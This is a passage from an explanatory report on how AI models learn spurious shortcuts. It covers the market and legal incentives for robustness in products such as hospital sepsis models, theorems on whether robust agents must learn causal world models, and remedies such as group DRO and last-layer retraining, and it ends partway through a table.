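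The figures from Nong and co-authors are close to the 2023 shares for "all or most models", so many of the remaining hospitals had probably tested some of their models. In 2024, 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy and 15% didn't know, so about 3% had tested none.

Testing is therefore more common than the first study suggested, but these figures may still overstate how much buyers know. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% of those invited responded. A hospital can also run the wrong test. For example, a sepsis model can look much better than it is if the hospital counts scores from patients who already have sepsis.

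Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that bought their models were less likely to test them than hospitals that built their own. Hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more. The hospitals that depend most on a vendor's claims may therefore be the least able to check them. ONC found more testing among customers of the leading electronic health record vendor, but those customers may just be larger hospitals with more staff to do it.

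Buyers may not learn much after installation either. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of frameworks for buying and monitoring AI. Of those frameworks, 84% covered planning but only 24% covered continuous improvement, and none explained when to retire a tool.

### What happened to Epic's sales?

Epic kept growing after researchers at Michigan published their critical study in 2021, which suggests that buyers don't punish weak models. In 2024 it made its largest net gain in hospitals on record and reached 42.3% of US acute care hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* reports that Epic added another 77 hospitals in 2025 and lost one customer, which brought its share to 43.7%.

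Sales of record software are a crude measure of the penalty because hospitals also use the software for ordering, billing and keeping notes, and can switch off a bad sepsis model without replacing the rest. Epic might also have grown faster with a better model. But bundling protects a vendor from competition over any one component. ONC found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record vendor in 2024. About half also used models from other companies, so rivals can sell to these customers, but they have to compete with a product already installed.

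Epic defended its record after Patel and colleagues published their review of its models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson replied that most of the studies covered older models, and pointed to the new version's local tuning and independent validation. This defence suggests Epic thinks customers care whether its models work at their hospitals.

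### Why hidden quality weakens competition

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as his example. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw them, and the average quality of the cars left on sale falls.

The same thing could happen with the photograph-sorting product. When 10% of uses are shifted, the robust version saves customers $3.50 per photograph if they bear the full cost of errors, and it costs the seller only 50 cents more. If half of all sellers offer it but buyers can't tell which ones, a buyer should pay at most $1.75 extra for a product chosen at random. A seller who switches to the shortcut version still collects the $1.75 and saves 50 cents. Once every seller has switched, buyers have no reason to pay extra. Test scores make the problem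 worse, because buyers who trust them will pay more for the shortcut version.

A guarantee could solve this. Compensating customers for every error would cost the seller $10 per photograph with the robust rule and $13.50 with the shortcut, so the robust seller could offer better terms. But even the robust rule may fail under other shifts, and the seller can't control how customers use the product. Contracts can also make customers bear the losses. JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

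Disclosure is another remedy, and US policy may soon require less of it. A federal rule finalised in 2023 made developers of certified health record software disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, including how it was built and validated. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to cut costs for developers and hospitals by removing this requirement. The change was still a proposal in August 2026, when The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) criticised it. A hospital could learn from a model card whether anyone had tested the model elsewhere, though the card would not necessarily reveal a shortcut.

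### Recalls of medical devices

Manufacturers bear some of the cost when they recall a device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, some more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 79 came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that took the same regulatory route. That route doesn't require manufacturers to test a device prospectively on people.

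The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. They found a stronger link with public ownership (odds ratio 5.9). The researchers suggest that public companies may rush products to market, but these companies may also sell more units and so receive more complaints. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

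A later study found weaker evidence of a link between validation and recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall than devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. The earlier study's odds ratio of 2.8 lies within that interval, so the two results are compatible, although an odds ratio and a ratio of recall rates are not quite the same measure. Together, the studies suggest that unvalidated devices are riskier but don't establish by how much.

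Neither study identifies shortcuts as the cause of any recall. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors, which could include shortcuts, software bugs or faulty sensors. Recall counts also exclude failures that nobody notices, such as a model that is slightly less accurate at every new hospital. And a recall may cost little, because the FDA counts corrections as recalls, and a software correction can be an update.

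### Liability in the European Union

Until now, a patient harmed by faulty software in Europe has often had trouble making the developer pay. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes this by treating software as a product and making its manufacturer liable for defects, even without proof of negligence. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

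Several of its provisions suit shortcut failures well:

- A court must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could describe a sepsis alarm that misses sepsis.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect too hard to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.
- A mistake by someone else, such as a doctor who overlooked the same symptoms, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient.
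- The manufacturer can't use a contract to escape that liability.

Manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would be hard to use for a shortcut that ordinary external validation would have exposed. A developer who had published the model's error rates might do better by arguing that nobody was entitled to expect more from it.

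Local tuning can change who counts as the manufacturer. A hospital that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. If the hospital uses tuning tools that the developer supplies for that purpose, the developer has presumably authorised the change and remains liable.

The directive leaves out many of the losses that shortcuts cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. A hospital whose nurses lose time to a model's false alarms must rely on its contract or on other national law, and so must someone who loses money because software wrongly rejected their loan application. The directive therefore raises the seller's share of the cost for medical injuries but hardly changes it for most business software.

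National laws may not be ready by the deadline of 9 December 2026. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Rules will also differ somewhat between countries. Finland, for instance, will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge.

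A second law would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new version, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

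The AI Act's robustness duties, however, do not yet apply. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but the EU postponed that part of the act in July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

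The delay weakens the liability rules too. Under the new directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage the claimant suffered. Until the robustness duties apply, a patient can't rely on a breach of them to establish that presumption, although other medical device rules remain in force.

### Insurance and lawsuits

Insurance spreads the cost of failures, and it could also reward robustness if insurers charged less for well-tested products. So far, US insurers have moved toward excluding generative AI altogether. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three main exclusions published by the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims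 that arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for advertising and similar personal claims. The third removes cover for injury and property damage from a company's products and completed work, so it is the most relevant to developers.

In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, with 2,369 in force. There were none in mid-2025. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance and may benefit from customers' concern. It covers filings with state regulators, not policies or refused claims. An attorney told Insurance Journal (2026) that it was too early to know how broad insurers would make their exclusions.

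These clauses may not apply to the models with the clearest shortcuts. The standard wording, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, defines generative AI as a trained system that can "create content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies, but a pneumonia classifier produces only a score, and lawyers could argue over whether that is a response. Some insurers have gone further. Jones Day (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion from Berkley and notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some business losses.

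An exclusion makes the policyholder bear losses that the insurer would otherwise have paid. This strengthens a developer's incentive to make its system robust if the developer is the policyholder, but gives it no direct incentive if the policyholder is, for example, a builder who used AI to estimate a construction job. The exclusion also applies equally to carefully validated and fragile systems, so it doesn't reward developers for testing.

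Some claimants sue the software's developer, and others sue the company that used it. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The airline paid, but the tribunal did not find that a shortcut had caused the error. In July 2024, a US federal court let a job applicant sue Workday, a supplier of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. Workday denied discriminating. Hiring software could well learn shortcuts from past hiring decisions, but the court decided only that the claim could go ahead.

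### Were the famous failures caused by shortcuts?

Commentators often cite three expensive failures as evidence that unreliable AI costs companies money. None of them is a documented case of shortcut learning.

Zillow, a US property website, used price forecasts to buy houses and resell them. It announced in November 2021 that it would end this business, after writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter. The company blamed the difficulty of predicting prices several months ahead. A distribution shift may have contributed, because a model fitted to a fast-rising market will tend to overestimate prices when growth slows. But nobody has publicly identified a spurious cue that the model relied on, or shown that a different rule would have predicted the slowdown. Zillow may also have suffered from a selection effect. Homeowners know about problems missing from the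 data, so they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Zillow could therefore have lost money on the houses it bought even if its model was accurate for the average house.

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. In 2018, the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. According to STAT, IBM had trained the system largely on hypothetical patients devised by doctors at one New York hospital. Such unrepresentative training data can produce shortcuts, but the reports did not show that Watson had used one. A customer bore some of the losses from Watson. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project, which it abandoned, according to a University of Texas audit.

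Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, comes closest to showing that one failure can ruin a developer. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. An outside engineering review found that the robotaxi had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which its software was designed to pull over. The situation was unusual, but the known causes are a perception error and a badly chosen response, rather than reliance on a cue that had worked in training. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because regulators believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it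 and growing competition.

These cases do support the weaker claim that companies acting on their own models' outputs, as Zillow and Cruise did, can lose a great deal when the models are wrong. Such companies bear much more of the cost of errors than a company that sells scores to a hospital, so they have a stronger reason to pay for robustness.

### Is there a reliable estimate of the total cost?

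In a 2025 EY survey of 975 executives, 99% reported that their organisations had lost money to AI-related risks, and EY put the average loss at about $4.4 million. The most common risks included breaches of AI regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals, which have little to do with shortcuts. The executives estimated their own losses, and EY sells advice on managing these risks. The survey may be evidence that companies are worried, but it doesn't measure how much shortcuts cost.

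No one appears to have made a sound estimate of the total cost of shortcut failures. That would require knowing how often products are used in conditions that differ from their training data, how many of the resulting errors a robust rule would have avoided, and what those errors cost. Recall records and insurance filings contain none of these numbers.

It would be more realistic to start with a single product. The four-system comparison of Epic's two sepsis models produced the kind of data such a study would need. Researchers could count the septic patients that only the newer version flagged in time. An earlier alert might have saved nothing for patients whom doctors had already started to treat, so researchers would also need to count those, which would be harder.

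## Does robustness require a causal model?

A theorem supports the argument's third step, that only causal models fix shortcut failures. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result holds for any architecture and training method. However, the required set of shifts is enormous, and few products face anything like it.

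### The theorem

Here, an agent is anything that makes decisions to get a good payoff. An image classifier is an agent whose decision is a label and whose payoff is accuracy. The environment is a set of variables that affect one another, some of which the agent may not see. A causal model of the environment consists of a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and a table giving the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

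The shifts are mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, it may set the variable to a constant, add three to it, or swap yes and no. A mixture applies each of several local interventions with some probability.

If an agent that knows which mixture applies has a regret of at most δ for every mixture, then in almost all environments its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. When δ is small, the error in each reconstructed probability is at most proportional to δ. The reconstruction is exact, including the arrows, if regret is zero, but otherwise it may miss arrows for weak effects.

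The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not influence the variables that determine its payoff, and that no single policy be best under every distribution. If one policy were always best, an agent could do well without knowing anything about its environment. The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of payoffs but never their average. If someone drew an environment's probabilities at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of getting one of these exceptions would be zero.

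Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to find policies with small regret under these shifts. The regret grows in proportion to the errors. Robustness to this set of shifts is therefore approximately equivalent to knowing the causal model.

Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk, using symptoms and medical history. The doctor moves to a new ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't learn its consequences by making random decisions and watching what happens. To do well after every such change, a doctor or a medical AI would have to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A doctor who worked on only two wards could instead memorise a set of rules for each.

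### How bets reveal a causal model

The proof reconstructs the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. In a simplified version, X may cause Y, and each is either 0 or 1. An experimenter holds X at some value x, then leaves Y alone with probability p and otherwise forces it to 0. The agent knows x and p but can't see Y. It bets on the value of Y and earns one point if it is right.

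Y equals 1 with probability p × P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)), and the agent should bet on 1 when this exceeds one half. The best bet therefore flips at

p = 1 / (2 P(Y = 1 | do(X = x))).

An observer who doesn't know how X and Y are related can find the flip by varying p. If the flip comes at p = 0.556 when X is set to 1, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9. If it comes at p = 0.833 when X is set to 0, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 0.6. These probabilities differ, so X affects Y.

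When the probability that Y is 1 is below one half, the agent never bets on 1, so the experimenter has to force Y to 1 instead of 0. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example where this happens when X is 0. The bet flips at 5/7, which shows that Y is 0 with probability 0.7. When X is 1, Y is 0 with probability 0.1.

An agent that confused observing with intervening would fail such a test. In the barometer example, it would bet on rain after someone pushed the needle down, and would win 30% of its bets instead of 70%. Its regret would be 40 wins per hundred bets, so an agent with low regret can't be making this mistake.

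The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works backwards to their causes. It assumes that the observer knows the payoff function and has a complete list of the relevant variables.

Regret makes the reconstruction less precise. An agent with a regret of up to δ may choose the wrong bet whenever the two bets differ by no more than δ in expected payoff, so it may switch bets slightly early or late. At a regret of 0.05, the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95 for a true probability of 0.9, and from 0.57 to 0.63 for a true probability of 0.6. These ranges are far apart, but at a regret of 0.2 they meet at 0.75, and the observer can no longer be sure that X affects Y. If X raised the probability only from 0.88 to 0.90, a regret of little more than 0.01 would hide the effect. A product that makes good but imperfect decisions may therefore have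 learned only the strongest causal relationships.

### Shifts in every relevant variable

The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with shifts in every variable that affects the payoff, including those it can't observe. Mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over these variables, so the agent has to do well in all possible populations, most of which no customer will ever have.

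The shape rule from the cow-and-camel example shows how much depends on this assumption. If only the backgrounds can change, by any mixture of local interventions, even a program given the exact changes would classify at most 95% of the photographs correctly. The shape rule always gets 90% right, so its regret never exceeds 5 percentage points, even though it does not represent causes. Its regret becomes large only if the shifts can also affect the shape cue. If that cue were reversed, the shape rule would be right 10% of the time, while a program given that information could use the background and still score 95%.

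Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of shifts would have learned part of the causal model, but they did not prove it. The set of shifts in their theorem also excludes new variables and selection effects, both of which matter in practice. Zillow faced a selection effect because homeowners tended to accept its offers when the offers were too high. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and still fail in a real market.

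### Shifts that the agent knows about

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the result stronger, because adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that did well without the information could do equally well with it, by ignoring it. An agent facing an unknown shift therefore needs at least the knowledge it would need if the shift were known.

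The post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* objects that real agents have to detect changes through sensors, which are part of the world. This limits what the proof applies to but doesn't undermine it. In the betting example, an agent that didn't know p would have to make the same bet for every p, and it would lose every time the experimenter forced Y to the other value. No uninformed agent can have low regret there, so the theorem is true of uninformed agents only because none meet its condition.

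Many products are in a similar position. A sepsis model usually receives no explicit signal when doctors start ordering blood cultures more freely, although the change might show up in its inputs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a way to plan when the shift is unknown, but the method requires a causal model from the start. The planner assigns probabilities to the possible shifts and updates them as it makes observations.

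### Decisions that change the environment

The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the relevant variables, such as labelling a photograph, which doesn't change the animal in it. It doesn't cover a sepsis alert, which may lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, or a robot's movements, which affect what it faces next. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* calls this restriction "pretty major", while Richens and Everitt said that it mainly simplified their proofs.

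Later work mostly supports the claim that robust agents learn causal models. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions alter their environment. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent's decisions are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier, shorter paper covered only agents with zero regret, and its algorithm could not recover the probabilities of variables that the agent's decision directly affects. An observer may therefore learn least from the extension about the consequences of the agent's own actions.

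### What the training data must contain

The theorem also limits what developers can achieve with a given dataset. Researchers divide questions about cause and effect into three levels. Observational questions ask how often things occur together, interventional questions ask what happens if someone sets a variable, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The causal hierarchy theorem, published by Bareinboim and colleagues in 2022, states that observational data almost never settle all interventional questions, however much data there is.

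A long record of barometer needle positions and rainfall is compatible with the needle causing the rain, the rain moving the needle, or air pressure affecting both. These explanations predict different results if someone pushes the needle.

By contrast, Richens and Everitt showed that the best decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the answer to every interventional question about the variables that affect the payoff. No training method can therefore use observational data alone to produce an agent that makes these decisions, unless the developer adds correct assumptions about how the data arose. The theorem shows only that an agent that can't learn the causal model can't generalise to the full set of shifts. The research group Causal Incentives (2024) overstated this result when it concluded, in slides on the theorem, that such an agent can't generalise.

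Developers can also get causal information without experiments. Richens and Everitt point out that even unlabelled data from a new setting can help. If the kind of animal determines what a photograph looks like, a change in the mix of animals will change the photographs, whereas if the photograph determined the label, changing the labels would not change the photographs. Data from several hospitals could help in a similar way, because some causal relationships stay the same between hospitals while others change.

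### A causal model need not be a separate component

The theorem shows that an observer could recover a causal model from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent contains a separate component that it consults before deciding. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* therefore calls the term "world model" misleading, and compares the theorem to a classic result in economics. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, an economist can calculate a utility function from them, even if the person doesn't have one in mind.

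A lookup table that listed the best decision for every shift would satisfy the theorem, although few people would call it a reasoning system. The table would also be impractically large. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions, counting the one that leaves it unchanged, so ten such variables have more than a million combinations, not counting mixtures. A causal model stores the same information far more compactly, which is a practical reason to use one when there are many shifts.

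An ordinary neural network could also learn the information without a developer building it in. The theorem therefore doesn't favor products sold as "causal AI" over networks trained on sufficiently varied data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) provides some evidence on this. When two models had the same training data and full information about the environment, the one without a causal diagram did as well as the one with it, though the diagram helped when some information was hidden. Having a component called a world model doesn't guarantee robustness either. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that most of the learned world models it tested became much worse at planning after mild visual changes.

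Even with this qualification, the result is stronger than earlier ones. The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is known for saying that every good controller must be a model of the system it controls, but it allows the "model" to be trivial. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) shows only that an observer can interpret a successful agent as having a model of its environment. By contrast, an observer could calculate the environment's true probabilities from the decisions that Richens and Everitt consider.

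### Agents that pursue many goals

A robust agent handles many environments with one goal. A general agent handles many goals in one environment, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about it. Their world model gives the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The goals are sequences of steps, such as fetching a part and then fitting it, and a goal's depth n is the number of steps. If the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, its decisions determine every P to within

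√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

This proof also works by finding the point where a decision flips. Suppose a robot's gripper works 70% of the time. Before 100 attempts, an experimenter lets the robot choose whether to aim for more than k successes or at most k. The robot should choose "more than k" when k is 69 or lower and "at most k" when k is 70 or higher. The value of k at which it switches shows how reliable the gripper is.

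For a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the maximum error is 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. For a probability of 0.01, the maximum error at a depth of 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent could therefore be good at long tasks without an accurate estimate of how likely a rare accident is, even though its customers may worry about rare accidents most.

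Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This suggests that the result can hold for imperfect agents, at least in small environments.

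They also proved that short-sighted agents don't need such a model. If every goal is to reach some state immediately after the first action, an agent can choose optimally without its decisions revealing anything about how large the probabilities are. Photo classifiers and sepsis alarms make decisions one step at a time, so the theorem about general agents doesn't apply to them. The theorem about robust agents could still apply, because it concerns changes in the environment, not the length of a plan.

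Handling new environments requires more causal knowledge than handling new goals. If a heating controller can predict how each of its settings affects a room's temperature and humidity, it can plan for any combination of the two without modeling whether humidity affects temperature. But it would need to model that effect to predict what happens when someone installs a dehumidifier. An agent that can do many tasks may therefore still rely on shortcuts that fail when its environment changes.

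### Theorems from 2026

The theorem about general agents assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate δ below one half. Some limit like this is necessary, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options has at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything.

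*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirement from good performance on every task to good performance on average. This is more realistic, but an agent can meet it and still be wrong about situations that rarely occur in the tests, much as a model with high average accuracy can still fail on a small group of images.

Nayebi also showed when an agent needs memory. Suppose two patients have identical latest test results, but their earlier records put the chance of sepsis at 80% for one and 20% for the other. An agent that considers only the latest results has to treat them alike. If it bets on sepsis for both, it has an 80% chance of being right about the first patient and a 20% chance for the second. Its average success rate is 50%, which is 37.5% lower than the 80% it could have achieved by using the earlier records. An agent with low regret on such cases must therefore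 keep track of those records.

When agents see only part of their environment, simple bets reveal less about what they know. A best bet shows only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proved that two environments can have different probabilities but the same best bet in every test, so an observer can't use the bets to tell them apart. Having the agent choose between betting on each event and entering lotteries with different odds solves the problem, because the agent's preference switches near the true probability.

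Even full knowledge of the effects of interventions isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions. If two treatments each cure half of all patients, they may cure the same half or opposite halves. A system could therefore choose well between treatments but be unable to tell whether a patient who died would have survived with the other one. Customers who want such explanations, perhaps for a lawsuit, need more than robustness.

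Other results from 2026 show that an agent with only a few tasks may need to know little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, for an observer who initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning the optimal policy for one payoff provides exactly n log m bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Fully describing such an environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the observer would learn very little about most of them. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that agents able to carry out users' requests must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to those requests. In the paper's tests with tabletop robots, partial models also earned higher rewards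 than full ones.

In all these theorems, the knowledge an agent needs depends on its tasks. As Nayebi puts it, "Necessity is task-relative". An agent doesn't need to learn a distinction that its tasks never test.

### How much robustness do customers need?

A commercial product's tasks are whatever customers will pay for, so Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to it only to the extent that customers demand low regret under many different shifts. Suppose a seller's customers fall into two known groups, one whose backgrounds match the training data and one whose backgrounds are completely reversed. The seller could give the first group the background rule and the second group the same rule with its answers swapped. Both groups would get 95% accuracy, the best possible from these two cues, and the product would contain hardly any causal knowledge.

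The theorem describes agents that must adapt without new training, so retraining is another way to avoid its conclusion. A hospital that tunes Epic's version 2 on its own records relies on local data instead of general causal knowledge. That works only if the hospital has enough records and its conditions change slowly. Retraining wouldn't help a robot that must work in an unfamiliar building on its first day, or a company that wants to know the effect of a price it has never charged.

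The demand for causal knowledge should therefore be strongest where changes are frequent, varied and too costly to learn from by trial and error. Even there, customers may have trouble checking that a system has the causal knowledge they paid for. Bellot, Richens and Everitt showed in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observing a competent agent in familiar environments only bounds what it will do after a shift, and that these bounds can't be tightened without further assumptions.

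The theorem provides even less support for the claim that products must act, since people could act on the predictions of a causal model that has no goals of its own. But the same model could also help a system pursue any other goal that depends on the variables the model covers, which is one reason causal knowledge comes up in arguments about safety.

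## Can developers fix shortcuts without causal models?

Developers can fix many shortcuts without a causal model if they know which cue is at fault or have some labelled data from the place where the product will run. The theorem on robust agents is consistent with this, because it applies only to agents that must cope with an enormous range of shifts. These remedies work much less well when nobody has anticipated the shift, and developers can't use any of them to predict the effect of a treatment.

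### More varied data

The simplest remedy is to collect training data in which the shortcut fails. In the cow-and-camel example, a small share of such photographs was enough. Developers can keep the same training method, but they need access to a place where the shortcut fails.

Adding a second source can also create a shortcut, as it did for the pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals. Developers who add a source may therefore need to make each label equally common in all their sources.

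If new photographs are hard to get, developers can edit the ones they have, for example by randomly changing the colours. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as a way of removing features, since a model learns to ignore whatever the edits make unreliable. It helps only if the edits break the correlation that the shortcut relies on.

### Training for the worst group

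Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a rare group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[loss(θ; x, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, g for a group such as water birds on land, and E_g for the average over that group's examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave each group a weight that rises when the group's loss is high and scaled the model's updates by those weights. This added less than 5% to the running time.

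The new objective often achieves little by itself. As Steinmann and colleagues also note, a large network can memorise the exceptions, which leaves almost no training error to reduce in any group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where gender is a spurious cue for hair colour, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more heavily than usual or by stopping training early. Group DRO scored 86.7% with the heavier penalty and 88.3% with early stopping.

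On Waterbirds, the best settings raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Labelling is the main expense, because someone has to suspect that the background is a shortcut and then record it for all 4,795 training images.

### Retraining only the last layer

Most of an image network turns pixels into features, and its last layer weights those features to choose a label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network can learn good features and then weight them badly. They trained a network on bird pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst was only 38.4%, but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background.

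Their remedy is to train the network as usual, discard its last layer, and train a new one on a small dataset in which every group is the same size. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. In MNLI, the spurious cue is negation. In CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, the cue is any mention of a demographic group such as women or Muslims.

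| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO, but it needed group labels only for a small held-out set. Once the features of 1.2 million images had been computed, training a new last layer on them took only minutes on one graphics processor.

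Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, so a customer whose data match the training data would get a slightly worse product. The method also depends on the network having learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover those features well when the shortcut was perfectly reliable in training and far simpler than the real cue, as with the digits stacked on vehicles. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

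Reliance on texture was harder to remove. A standard ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of its decisions on images where shape and texture conflict. Training a new last layer on repainted images raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Both changes reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with the fully trained network.

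### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Suppose the cow and camel photographs have a third cue, a photographer's watermark that appears mostly on camels and indicates the right animal 93% of the time. The log-odds weights are 2.94 for background, 2.59 for the watermark and 2.20 for shape. Any two of these weights add up to more than the third, so the best rule is a majority vote.

A developer worried about backgrounds might then rebalance the data until the background no longer predicts the label. The watermark now outweighs shape whenever the two conflict, so the rule follows the watermark alone. In the table, a reversed cue is right only 10% of the time.

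| Rule | As in training | Background reversed | Watermark reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cues | 98.5% | 85.3% | 86.9% |
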